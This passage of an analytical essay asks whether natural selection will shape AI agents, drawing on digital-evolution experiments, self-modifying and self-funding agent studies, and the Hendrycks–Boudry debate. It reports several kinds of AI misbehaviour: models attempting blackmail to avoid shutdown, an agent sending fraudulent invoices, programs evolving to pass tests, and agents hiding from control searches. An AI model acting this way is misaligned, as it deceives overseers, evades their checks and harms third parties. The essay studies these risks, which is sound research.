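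Contracts would probably work well for copies that do an hour's work and are then deleted. Such a copy runs on its owner's machine and could not easily escape, even if it no longer agreed to be deleted. But contracts offer little protection against piracy in a country that ignores foreign copyrights, or in a war between powers that no court can restrain.

Groups that use contracts to achieve most of the gains from shared values may still be displaced. If shared values triple output and contracts multiply it by 2.9, the superorganism is about 3 per cent more productive, which is enough to displace the other groups when pay is close to running cost. If sharing values costs more than this advantage is worth, the groups that rely on contracts win. Nobody has measured the advantage or the cost.

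Hanson's argument about scale is harder to answer. Shulman shows how a group of copies could take over one kind of work. Hanson similarly expects the workers in a range of tasks to be copies of one highly trained emulation, which would make coordination somewhat easier. But success at one kind of work doesn't make a group best at all the others. Shulman's proposal for a singleton, in which several superorganisms enforce agreements with each other, doesn't require one group to take over everything.

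Shared values and contracts could also work together. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose "algorithmic corporations", owned by humans and run by AI systems, that could hold property, make contracts and be sued in their own names. The managing systems would need the corporation's computing power to achieve their goals, so Arbel and colleagues expect them to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Corporations that trusted the wrong systems would squander their resources and close. The managers of the surviving corporations would share goals, though subordinate systems with limited permissions might not.

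Companies already start and stop instances of AI models as needed, without relying on the instances to sacrifice themselves. Future systems may be less compliant. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown.

### When a group becomes an individual

Biologists call the largest steps in the history of cooperation major transitions. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) describes these as events in which individuals that used to live independently form a new, higher-level individual, as when single cells formed multicellular organisms or solitary insects formed colonies. The parts largely give up reproducing on their own, and the group has to keep conflicts between them in check. In some colonies of bees, ants and wasps, for example, workers prevent one another from reproducing.

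Bourke calls a transition fraternal if the partners are related and egalitarian if they aren't. The complex cells of animals and plants came from an egalitarian transition, in which one microbe engulfed another. Mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, descend from the engulfed microbe.

A group of copies would be closer to the fraternal kind. Howe and colleagues describe two features that keep conflict among an animal's cells low, though many animals manage without them. The animal grows from a single cell, so its cells start out as clones. It also sets aside early the cells that will produce eggs or sperm, so mutations elsewhere in the body die with it. Shulman's saved template would serve both purposes, because every worker starts from it and later copies wouldn't inherit a worker's changes unless the group saved them.

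A group of copies that acts as one would still not be a Darwinian individual until it had offspring of its own. A firm of copies might reproduce by using its profits to found other firms from the same template.

### Humans and AI as a single individual

In September 2025 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed in the journal *PNAS* that humans and AI could together form a new evolutionary individual. Their opening paragraphs, reproduced in MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describe an AI system spread throughout society that doesn't copy itself but learns from people and shapes what they do. They imagine a future in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the "informational hub", according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). They see early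 signs of this in AI's influence on careers and choice of partners, and in people's growing dependence on it.

Besides depending on each other, humans and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their characteristics as a unit before selection could act on the combination. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes a law that could bring this about. Every child would receive an AI device loaded with the contents of its parents' devices, and combinations that led to more children would become more common. Rainey expects humans and AI to eventually become so dependent on each other that the law would be unnecessary.

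He illustrates the idea with an experiment in which his laboratory grew communities of red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, the researchers discarded half the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose which communities to keep at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities with the most even mixture, both kinds survived. The experiment shows that an outside rule can make selection act on a partnership, but not that the partnership would last without the rule.

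Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, concedes that AI which doesn't reproduce could change how humans evolve but would largely fall short of forming an individual with them. He considers AI that children inherit from their parents the clearest candidate for forming one. But selection through human births is very slow. If one kind of human–AI combination left 10 per cent more children per generation than the rest, it would take about 1,800 years to grow from one in a thousand to a majority, and AI systems would change beyond recognition long before then.

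Businesses could make the transition much faster. They compete, but as Yudkowsky pointed out, a new company may have little in common with its parent. Rainey suggests that AI could change this if it stored a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions. Somebody could then copy the software to a new site and recruit people to work with it. Competition would favour the combinations of software and people that most reliably produced offspring like themselves, and people would keep their jobs by following the AI's routines.

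Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, which lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Having created AI would not protect humans from this. Hochberg calls such a transformation neither anomalous "nor necessarily threatening", because in many earlier transitions the parts lost their autonomy but formed more complex and stable kinds of organisation. The parts can still be destroyed, however, since even a healthy body routinely kills its own cells.

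## What evolving programs and self-funding agents have shown

Nobody has yet seen a firm of copies reproduce, but much simpler programs have been evolving inside computers since 1990. More recently, developers have built AI agents that rewrite their own code, and others that are supposed to pay for their own computing. These experiments are the most direct evidence of how selection acts on software, although most are small or run in artificial worlds.

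### Tierra and Avida

The ecologist Thomas Ray started Tierra in 1990 with one program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself into another part of the computer's memory. Random errors occasionally changed the copies. When the memory filled up, Tierra deleted old and faulty programs to make room for new ones. A program could write only in its own block of memory, but it could run its neighbours' code.

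Parasites soon appeared. These programs had lost the copying routine and ran a neighbour's instead. The best known had only 45 instructions. A parasite was little more than half as long as its host, so it took less processor time to copy, and parasites multiplied faster while hosts were plentiful. Their numbers fell as hosts became scarce. Then hosts that the parasites couldn't exploit appeared and took over. Later, some programs captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. Ray hadn't designed any of this or rewarded any particular behaviour.

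In Avida, a similar system that dates from 1993, programs can earn extra processor time by performing logical operations on numbers. Richard Lenski and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how evolution produces an ability that needs many parts. The hardest operation they rewarded compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where they agree. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded eight simpler operations, some of which could serve as steps towards it, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only the hardest one.

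Claus Wilke and colleagues (2001) used Avida to test whether robust programs can beat faster ones, as the formula for narrow peaks and broad plateaus predicts. From each of 40 ancestors they evolved two populations, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that came to dominate at the lower rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When these 12 pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the slower program won in every pair once the rate was high enough.

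Both systems eventually stopped producing anything new. Hu and Rong's *Spore in the Wild* (2025) attributes this to fixed rules and an unchanging environment, in which evolution stalled once the programs had adapted to their simple world and to each other. Researchers still build closed worlds, but with more capable agents. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes a project in which agents controlled by small neural networks live on a grid and change only through mutation. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) takes the same approach with more than 60,000 agents at once.

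### Passing the test

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), Joel Lehman and colleagues collected cases in which evolving programs surprised the researchers running them. One comes from Charles Ofria, a developer of Avida, who wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

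Copying rates held steady for a while and then started to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. These programs passed the test and then multiplied quickly in the main population. After he made the test inputs random, as they were in the main population, programs evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, at random, so some still passed the test.

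These programs were far too simple to know about the test. Ofria's procedure removed the mutants that copied quickly during the test and left those that copied quickly only afterwards. This resembles Harris's model, where deception spreads if it puts the deceiver at little disadvantage and evaluators seldom catch it.

In another case, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures in the 1990s. According to *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017), he scored them on behaviours such as moving forward instead of letting them reproduce by themselves. Some achieved high speeds by growing tall and falling over. Lehman and colleagues picked their cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often selection produces something the experimenter didn't intend.

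### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) applies selection to programs that are already competent. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement, but it uses tests instead of proofs. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code around it, including its tools and instructions. In each round, the system chooses parents from an archive of agents, and each parent writes a changed version of its own code. The system then tests the new agents on programming tasks and adds only those that still work to the archive. An agent with a mediocre score can stay, because a later improvement may build on it.

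After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems in its sample from SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model stayed the same, so the gain came from the code around it. The agents couldn't edit the fixed rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

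Later systems have loosened these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which rates agents by how well their descendants perform, an idea similar to Harris's lineage exponent. Other systems can also edit the procedure they use to improve themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Developers have less control over which traits are selected for as agents become able to change more of this procedure.

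### Unwanted changes in agents that learn

An agent can also change without competing against other versions, by saving what it learns from its work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how this affects safety. They let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, work through a set of software problems three times and write down strategies. The agent originally refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With its notes, it refused only 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Nobody had tampered with the agent, and the underlying model hadn't changed. When the researchers told it to treat the notes as references, not rules, refusals recovered only to 66.9 per cent.

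The change can be sudden. In another of their experiments, a customer-service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds. It behaved consistently until about round 60 and then became much less safe. Shortly before the change, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings.

Shao and colleagues also used software that searches for the best way to organise a coding agent's work. After 20 rounds, the winning arrangement made three attempts at each task and picked the best one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. A selection step that picks any answer over a refusal could explain the whole drop. If each attempt independently has a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, all three are refusals only roughly 4.8 per cent of the time. In one case the researchers examined, the selection step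 chose more detailed, working malicious code over a harmless simulation.

More recent models show similar problems. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants based on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Some of the assistants could update their instructions, memory or tools after each task, while others stayed fixed. The updates raised completion of later tasks from 35.7 to 47.2 per cent. But the assistants that could update themselves failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests, while the fixed ones failed in none.

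That contrast exaggerates the effect, because the researchers had searched for tests that the fixed assistant passed and the other failed. Across all 3,435 attempts during the search, the other assistant failed 32 per cent of the time and the fixed one 24 per cent. Even this gap is probably overstated, since the search kept revising tests to widen it. But some failures are easy to understand. One assistant wrote a tool that hid private details only when asked, and kept using the tool in other tasks.

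*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents became less safe even when they learned only from harmless tasks. Giving them examples of refusals helped, but they then refused too many legitimate requests.

All of these experiments measured behaviour, and none established whether the agents' values had changed. No agent left more successors than another, so selection among agents played no part in the changes. In the Price equation, they belong to the term for differences between parents and successors. Selection could easily begin later if a firm copied whichever assistant completed the most tasks, along with its notes and tools.

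### Agents that are supposed to pay their way

The Malthusian argument requires agents whose numbers depend on their earnings. In March 2026, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, gave a name to programs that earn enough to keep themselves running without human help. Such an agent breaks even if

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + computing and storage + transaction fees + failures and retries

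Qu and colleagues cite an AI model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or about $168 a week, and a developer whose agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. An agent with that running cost and those earnings would just about cover its costs if its other expenses were less than $32 a week. But Qu and colleagues admit to an "evidence gap". In benchmarks, agents can earn more than they cost on some kinds of task, but most benchmarks give the agent one isolated job at a time. Outside benchmarks, an agent has to find its own customers and avoid being banned or cheated.

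Conway Research's *Automaton*, a software project from February 2026, is an attempt to build self-funding agents. Each agent has a digital wallet and pays for its own computing. It switches to a cheaper model when its balance runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent is supposed to fund a child, which inherits three unchangeable rules. The first rule puts avoiding harm above survival. The project's description says that "selection pressure decides which lineages survive", but it gives no results.

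*Surviving as an AI Agent*, an article supposedly written by Tiphis, an agent on Conway's servers, claims that Tiphis created 371 other agents in a little over 230 hours of operation and that all of them are dead. Nobody has verified this. The 371 were short-lived workers with tasks of up to four hours, so they resembled temporary staff more than offspring. The article recommends several ways of earning money but doesn't mention any income. Researchers have seen AI systems copy themselves in controlled tests, but a copy can't keep running unless somebody pays for its computing.

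The most careful test so far is *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), in which six agents ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The researchers had first tried a simpler idea, a program that copied itself on a blockchain. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes their 2022 run of that program on a test network, where money has no value. The OpenLife agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before it ran out. From 9 May, the researchers instead paid an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of essays that one of the agents had written. The paper does not report any agent producing offspring.

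Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the low earnings. Websites demand phone numbers and other proof that a user is human, and agents that were good at solving assigned problems were much worse at finding profitable ones themselves. The experiment can't show whether the need to earn creates a drive to survive, because the researchers supplied that drive. In late April they removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents soon began doing far more on their own initiative, though other changes to the system may have contributed.

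Commercial experiments have gone no better. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent spent 24 hours running a phone app with 61 users. It gained five users and no revenue, and its funds fell from $350 to $250.50. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), also from Bottleneck Labs, tested seven leading models, each with $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had spent about $2,800 on model use and $360 on purchases, and had earned nothing. One had sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and the company immediately voided them.

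Three days is a short time to build a business, and newer models may do better. But the fake invoices illustrate Qu and colleagues' warning that an agent under pressure to earn money may drift into illegal business if it pays better. If a few strangers had paid the invoices, fraud would have been the only profitable strategy in the experiment, and it would have spread in a population where solvent agents multiply.

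### Seventy-seven thousand agents and few customers

iLands, by far the largest of these experiments, is a platform on which people create AI agents that try to earn their running costs online. According to figures its founder published in September 2026, reproduced in Smith (2026), more than 27,000 agents were each using about 23 cents' worth of computing a day. New agents started with between $3 and $10, enough for 13 to 43 days at that rate. Only 173 had run out of money, but the company was covering a large part of the costs.

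Hardly anyone seems to buy what the agents make. The journalist Jason Koebler has received hundreds of their emails and describes some in *Viral AI Agents Are Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are* (2026). One agent offers an article about working for 78 days and earning nothing, and another says its only customer was the person who created it. These emails overrepresent failures, since an agent with paying customers has less reason to ask journalists for work. The company's own page, *The User-Generated Agent Network* (iLands), overrepresents successes, such as an AI singer that licensed two songs for $100. At the average rate of 23 cents a day, that would pay to run an agent for more than a year, so a few agents may have covered their costs, at least at the subsidised price.

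By 23 October, the platform had 77,508 active agents, nearly three times as many as six weeks earlier. This growth depended on people who wanted to create agents and on a company willing to subsidise them, since the agents' earnings can't explain it. The company can restart an agent at any time, so running out of money isn't final. After Koebler asked for comment, the founder revived some agents whose balances had reached zero. Nothing iLands has published mentions agents with offspring.

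### Five generations of Spore.fun

One project, Spore.fun, did produce descendants. Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched it in December 2024. Each agent raised money from speculators by issuing its own cryptocurrency token and promoting it on the social network X. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. If the token did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent had to shut itself down. Children inherited their parent's settings with random changes, and according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), holders of the parent's tokens voted on the children's characteristics.

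Hu and Rong followed the project for four months and interviewed its developers. The founding agent had two children, and there were six agents in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 2025, all 13 descendants were dead. The founder was still running and had about $114,000 in its wallet, so it is probably the clearest case of an agent that could cover its own costs. But its money came from people speculating on a token, and it hadn't sold them any useful work.

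These agents also faced predators in the form of automated traders, which bought up new tokens the moment they went on sale and left newborn agents without other buyers. Successive generations used better defences, but human developers wrote them, whereas Tierra's hosts evolved their own resistance.

The first two children, Adam and Eve, also show how quickly exact copies can diverge. They had identical code but different conversations on X. Within about two weeks, Adam rejected a proposal to let people contribute to its children's design, while Eve welcomed it. Tong then set different rules for each one's descendants, so a difference that began in two agents' memories became a difference between lineages. Thirteen descendants are too few to tell whether either set of rules was better or one lineage was luckier.

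### Which conditions for natural selection each case meets

| Case | Variation | Heredity | Differences in reproduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tierra | Random copying errors | Programs copy their own code | Yes, over many generations in a closed world |
| Avida | Random copying errors | Programs copy their own code | Yes, partly through rewards that researchers set |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Changes that the agents write | New agents keep most of their parent's code | Yes, but fixed rules choose the parents |
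| Self-evolving assistants | Updates to notes, tools and instructions | Updates persist within one agent | None |
| Automaton | Part of the design | Part of the design | No reported results |
| OpenLife and iLands | Agents differ from one another | No reported offspring | None |
| Spore.fun | Random changes and votes | Children receive their parent's settings | Yes, but only 13 descendants |

None of these systems has had an open population competing over many generations. Tierra and Avida ran for many generations, but in sealed worlds with very simple programs. Spore.fun was open to the outside world, but it lasted only five generations and needed repeated human help. iLands is both open and large, but people decide the number of agents and their initial traits, so it is closer to the breeder scenario than to the ecosystem scenario.

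## Whether humans or open competition decide which AI systems multiply

People still decide how many AI agents run on platforms such as iLands. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, expects this control to offer little protection. He thinks competition between firms and between armies will determine which AI systems spread, whatever their developers intend, and that these systems will tend to deceive people and resist being switched off. His critics answer that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs, and that most dogs are obedient.

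### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise decide which systems survive.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. It produces altruism only in special circumstances, and he argues that AI development doesn't provide them.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Even if some developers build unselfish systems, he expects less careful developers to build others that outcompete them.

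Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. The behaviour need not be intentional. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs, for example, leaves more cubs of his own because the mother is soon ready to mate again. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, applies the word to any trait that expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. That would include a system that helps people build more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to interpret.

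Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over somebody's job is often selfish in this sense too. Including such systems makes the second premise easier to accept but the conclusion less alarming, because a new model of tractor that put farmhands out of work would also count as selfish. Justifying alarm requires showing that competition favours AI systems that deceive people, gather power or resist shutdown.

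Hendrycks describes how competition could come to decide which AI systems multiply. In his scenario, one company tells its agents not to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options, so they do better, and other companies copy them. After months without having to correct their agents, companies stop checking the agents' work to save money. Later they give the agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, because companies that hold back lose business. Armies are under the same pressure from their enemies. An agent that is deeply embedded in a company's operations is also harder to switch off, so it is more likely to survive, even if it has no desire to.

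He argues from the history of AI that developers have repeatedly given up safety properties for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Its successors learned from experience, and large language models acquired abilities their makers hadn't predicted. These examples show that competition can make systems harder to understand, but not that it makes them selfish.

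Whether the lawbreaking agent wins depends on enforcement. Suppose an agent earns $100 a day and can break the law once every fifty days to earn another $100. It has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, in which case it loses the extra money and pays a $500 fine. Breaking the law then gains it $40 on average, or 0.8 per cent of what it earns in fifty days, and that advantage would compound. If the fine is $1,000, breaking the law costs it $10 on average, so the honest agent wins in an equally competitive market.

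### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had offered only verbal arguments, although evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, and Cowen asked how well tested a model should be before a prominent researcher announces such a figure.

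Cowen wanted any model to include two kinds of human influence. First, people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and he pointed out that not everyone wants a ruthless assistant. Second, people can use contracts to control AI systems. An employer who can't watch the work can tie pay to the results. An AI system that doesn't mind risk can accept pay that rises and falls entirely with the results, which gives it every reason to work as hard as the job is worth. One that dislikes risk will want some guaranteed pay and will work less hard. If an AI system hardly works at all, people will stop investing in it and it will die out.

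Researchers have since built such models, not all of which support Cowen's optimism. In Harris's model, humans allocate all the computing power, but deception still spreads if it adds to what a program earns by honest ability. Systems can also please people without serving them well. Hendrycks notes that developers reward AI systems for saying what people believe is true, which encourages the systems to tell users what they want to hear. The forum post *AI and Evolution* argues that people can judge these systems only by their results, so they will copy whichever system achieves its goals best, even if it uses harmful methods nobody has detected. Contracts don't solve this, because an agent that earns a commission on sales has a reason to lie to customers if lying sells more.

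Still, Cowen identified a real gap. The example of the fine shows that the same competition can favour opposite traits depending on what people reward and punish, so forecasters have to estimate how strong those rewards and punishments will be.

### Blind selection and domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but they deny that selfishness follows. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which populations can be more or less Darwinian. A population is more Darwinian if copying is accurate but not perfect, if small changes in design usually have small effects on fitness, and if success depends more on an individual's own traits than on luck. Many populations meet only some of these criteria. For example, empires grow at different rates but don't have clearly defined offspring, and most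 computer viruses multiply but don't mutate.

Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension for AI is how much intelligent agents direct the process. People can direct the variation, by choosing what to change, or the selection, by choosing what to keep. They consider directing selection more important, because a breeder who relies entirely on random mutations can still steer the outcome.

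Dogs are the main example. An animal is usually defined as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. In many breeds, people killed aggressive dogs or didn't breed from them, which made the breeds meek and obedient. These dogs met all of Lewontin's conditions, yet selection made them less selfish.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. They say he uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that selection acts on AI systems, then draws a conclusion about selfishness that holds only for blind selection, where nobody chooses what survives. Hendrycks had written in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. His critics agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but say it is crucial to what selection produces.

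They don't claim that domesticated systems are safe. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Domestication can also be partial. Most house cats choose their own mates, so people control their reproduction only loosely.

AI systems that escaped human control wouldn't necessarily undergo blind selection either, since they could plan their own successors. Boudry and Friederich doubt that a superintelligent system would submit to a process as clumsy as unguided evolution. They may be right about a single system with no rivals. But if there were many systems, those whose plans led to the fastest growth would become the most common, even if planning had completely replaced random mutation.

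### What aviation and nuclear power show

Hendrycks acknowledges that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers who want to fly safely, and flying has become much safer. Boudry and Friederich note that the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and that the resulting legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of energy produced, even though critics once predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

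Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate for two reasons. It has so many uses that nobody can list everything that might go wrong, and engineers understand much less about how it works. But they argue that having many uses also exposes each system to many kinds of tests and pressures, which don't particularly favor selfishness.

Aviation shows that competition can favour safety when buyers can see the danger and face it themselves. A plane crash is obvious and kills the airline's own customers, so travellers can switch to a safer airline. By contrast, an AI agent that cheats suppliers on its owner's behalf harms people who never chose it and may not find out about the cheating.

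### Traits that breeders can't observe

Breeders shaped animals and crops for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Boudry and Friederich use this to argue that people can also domesticate AI systems they don't understand, although they admit that breeding without understanding sometimes goes wrong, as with potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

Müller and colleagues object that tests of complex AI systems will inevitably look at outward behaviour, so they can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks. If developers test it on 10,000 tasks, they have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a failure, so they are unlikely to find the fault and select against it. They would need about three million tasks to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Once the system handles ten million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times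 a day.

Dog breeders can select against biting without knowing what causes it, because a dog that bites strangers will usually do so where somebody can see it. Bad behavior is harder to select against in an AI system that behaves well only during tests. Boudry and Friederich consider a system that is already somewhat selfish, understands what its developers are looking for, and hides its motives. They reply that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For the process to count as Darwinian, they add, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

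Ofria's experiment with Avida weakens both replies. He selected against programs that copied themselves quickly, and this produced programs that stopped copying only during his test, although they had no motives to hide. Nobody has shown that a drive for dominance has spread among AI systems in this way. Ofria found the problem because he could still measure copying rates in the main population, and developers who also monitor systems after release can likewise catch some of what their tests miss.

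### Many breeders with different aims

The dog-breeding analogy also seems to hold only if somebody controls which systems multiply. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can copy and modify the model, so users, hobbyists and rival firms all influence which versions spread. *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, says this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology" and adds that selection happens at several stages. A firm may select for docility, then a platform may select for whatever keeps users engaged, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers.

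Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and that nobody would call this blind selection. Breeders with different tastes select for different traits, so a single selfish type is less likely to take over. If criminals breed AI systems for attacks, or companies breed them to be addictive, he blames human intentions, much as he would for cigarettes.

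Nearly everybody who buys an AI agent wants it to be cheap, capable and able to work with little supervision, even if their tastes differ in other ways, as when one dog owner wants a sheepdog and another wants a lapdog. If a trait that weakens human control comes with those shared advantages, all these buyers will favour agents that have it, even if none of them wants the trait itself.

Suppose 99 of every 100 agents ask their owners before spending money. The other doesn't, so it wastes less time and multiplies 1 per cent faster per generation. Agents that don't ask will make up half the population after about 460 generations, or sooner if other owners change their agents' settings to keep up. Each owner has controlled their own agents throughout, but nobody has chosen the overall result. The owners could still reverse it, for example by supporting a law that required every agent to ask,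 but only while the agents still needed owners.

### How breeding could turn into an ecosystem

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library. They place many current methods in the breeder scenario. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives some of their examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt repeatedly vary the wording of prompts and keep whatever works best for a goal set by humans. AutoML-Zero, also given its goal by humans, started with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered central ideas of machine learning.

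The researchers expect several developments to push AI towards the ecosystem scenario. Agents are starting to handle more of their own reproduction, such as writing new versions, acquiring computing power and setting themselves up on new machines. People are also selecting AI systems for intelligence. Farmers could breed cows for milk without losing control of the herd, because a cow that gives more milk is no better at opening gates. But more intelligent AI systems may be better at deceiving people and escaping, as the researchers warn in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

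Attempts to regain control of self-copying software agents can make escape more likely. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics because the drugs kill the vulnerable ones and leave the rest to multiply, and the same could happen with software. If one agent in 10,000 is good at hiding, each search might destroy 99 per cent of the ordinary agents but only half of the good hiders. If both kinds then multiply at the same rate between searches, the good hiders would make up about 93 per cent of the surviving agents after three searches.

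| Searches completed | Share of agents that are good at hiding |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 93% |

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that only perfect control avoids this problem. The example suggests that imperfect control could also work if it were fast enough. The hidden agents survive only if their numbers at least double between searches. If searches are too frequent for that, their share still rises, but their numbers fall until none are left. How quickly a copy can find another machine therefore matters as much as how well it hides.

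AI systems could also evolve faster than organisms by adding ready-made parts. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this with bacteria picking up resistance genes and with cancer. Cancer cells don't have to evolve the ability to grow or move through tissue from scratch, because they can switch back on the instructions for building an embryo that are already in the body's genome. An agent might likewise find public code for renting a server or getting past a filter.

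Such a system also wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people. The rabies virus has no brain, but it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that began to produce oxygen by photosynthesis, released enough of it into the air to make much of the Earth uninhabitable for older forms of life. AI systems that multiplied without limit would eventually compete with people for energy and other resources, even if they weren't hostile.

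### The claim of a new major transition

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that all this could lead to a new major transition in evolution, a concept that Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in 1995. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains that the pair defined such transitions mainly as changes in how living things store and transmit information. Critics have complained that the original list of eight transitions lacked unity because the origin of language, for example, didn't merge people into a larger individual.

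The 2026 paper points to early signs in AI. Systems are becoming more complex, developers pass on abilities through small add-on files and merged models, and teams of agents are beginning to work as units. But the paper also names two conditions that AI hasn't met, because humans still maintain the machines and the rules for deploying AI systems limit open-ended evolution.

In an article republished by Open Forum, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks replies that similar trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they don't yet show a major transition. He thinks a close partnership between humans and machines could become one if it created a new kind of individual. By that standard, Szathmáry's darkest prediction, that AI may replace humans, would still be a disaster but not necessarily a major transition, because one kind of agent can drive out another without the two merging.

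### Is AI about to go feral?

Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette on 19 May 2026. He agrees that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous and thinks some systems will probably go feral eventually, either by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. But he denies that current methods are bringing this close. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry points out that its agents reproduce largely according to their scores on coding tests that humans chose, and that none copies itself outside the laboratory.

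He also doubts that greater intelligence makes AI systems harder to control, because chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without trying to escape. The comparison doesn't prove much, since chess programs can only choose moves. Developers are now making AI systems better at writing code and operating computers, which are the skills a system would need to copy itself.

If some systems did go feral, Boudry expects a long arms race and no final victory for either side. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and decades of computer viruses haven't caused a real catastrophe. People would also have obedient AI systems to help them hunt the feral ones. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, reports that domestication often leaves organisms less able to thrive in nature, though many have thrived there anyway. The first feral AI systems might be similarly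 ill-equipped, given how little money the agents in OpenLife earned.

The record of computer viruses is less reassuring than Boudry suggests. He mentions that some viruses alter their own code, but he and Friederich had earlier classed most viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because they don't vary, so their history is weak evidence about programs that could evolve. The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while AI systems need people to maintain their machines. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, and so would a feral AI system that killed the people who run its power stations and repair its computers.

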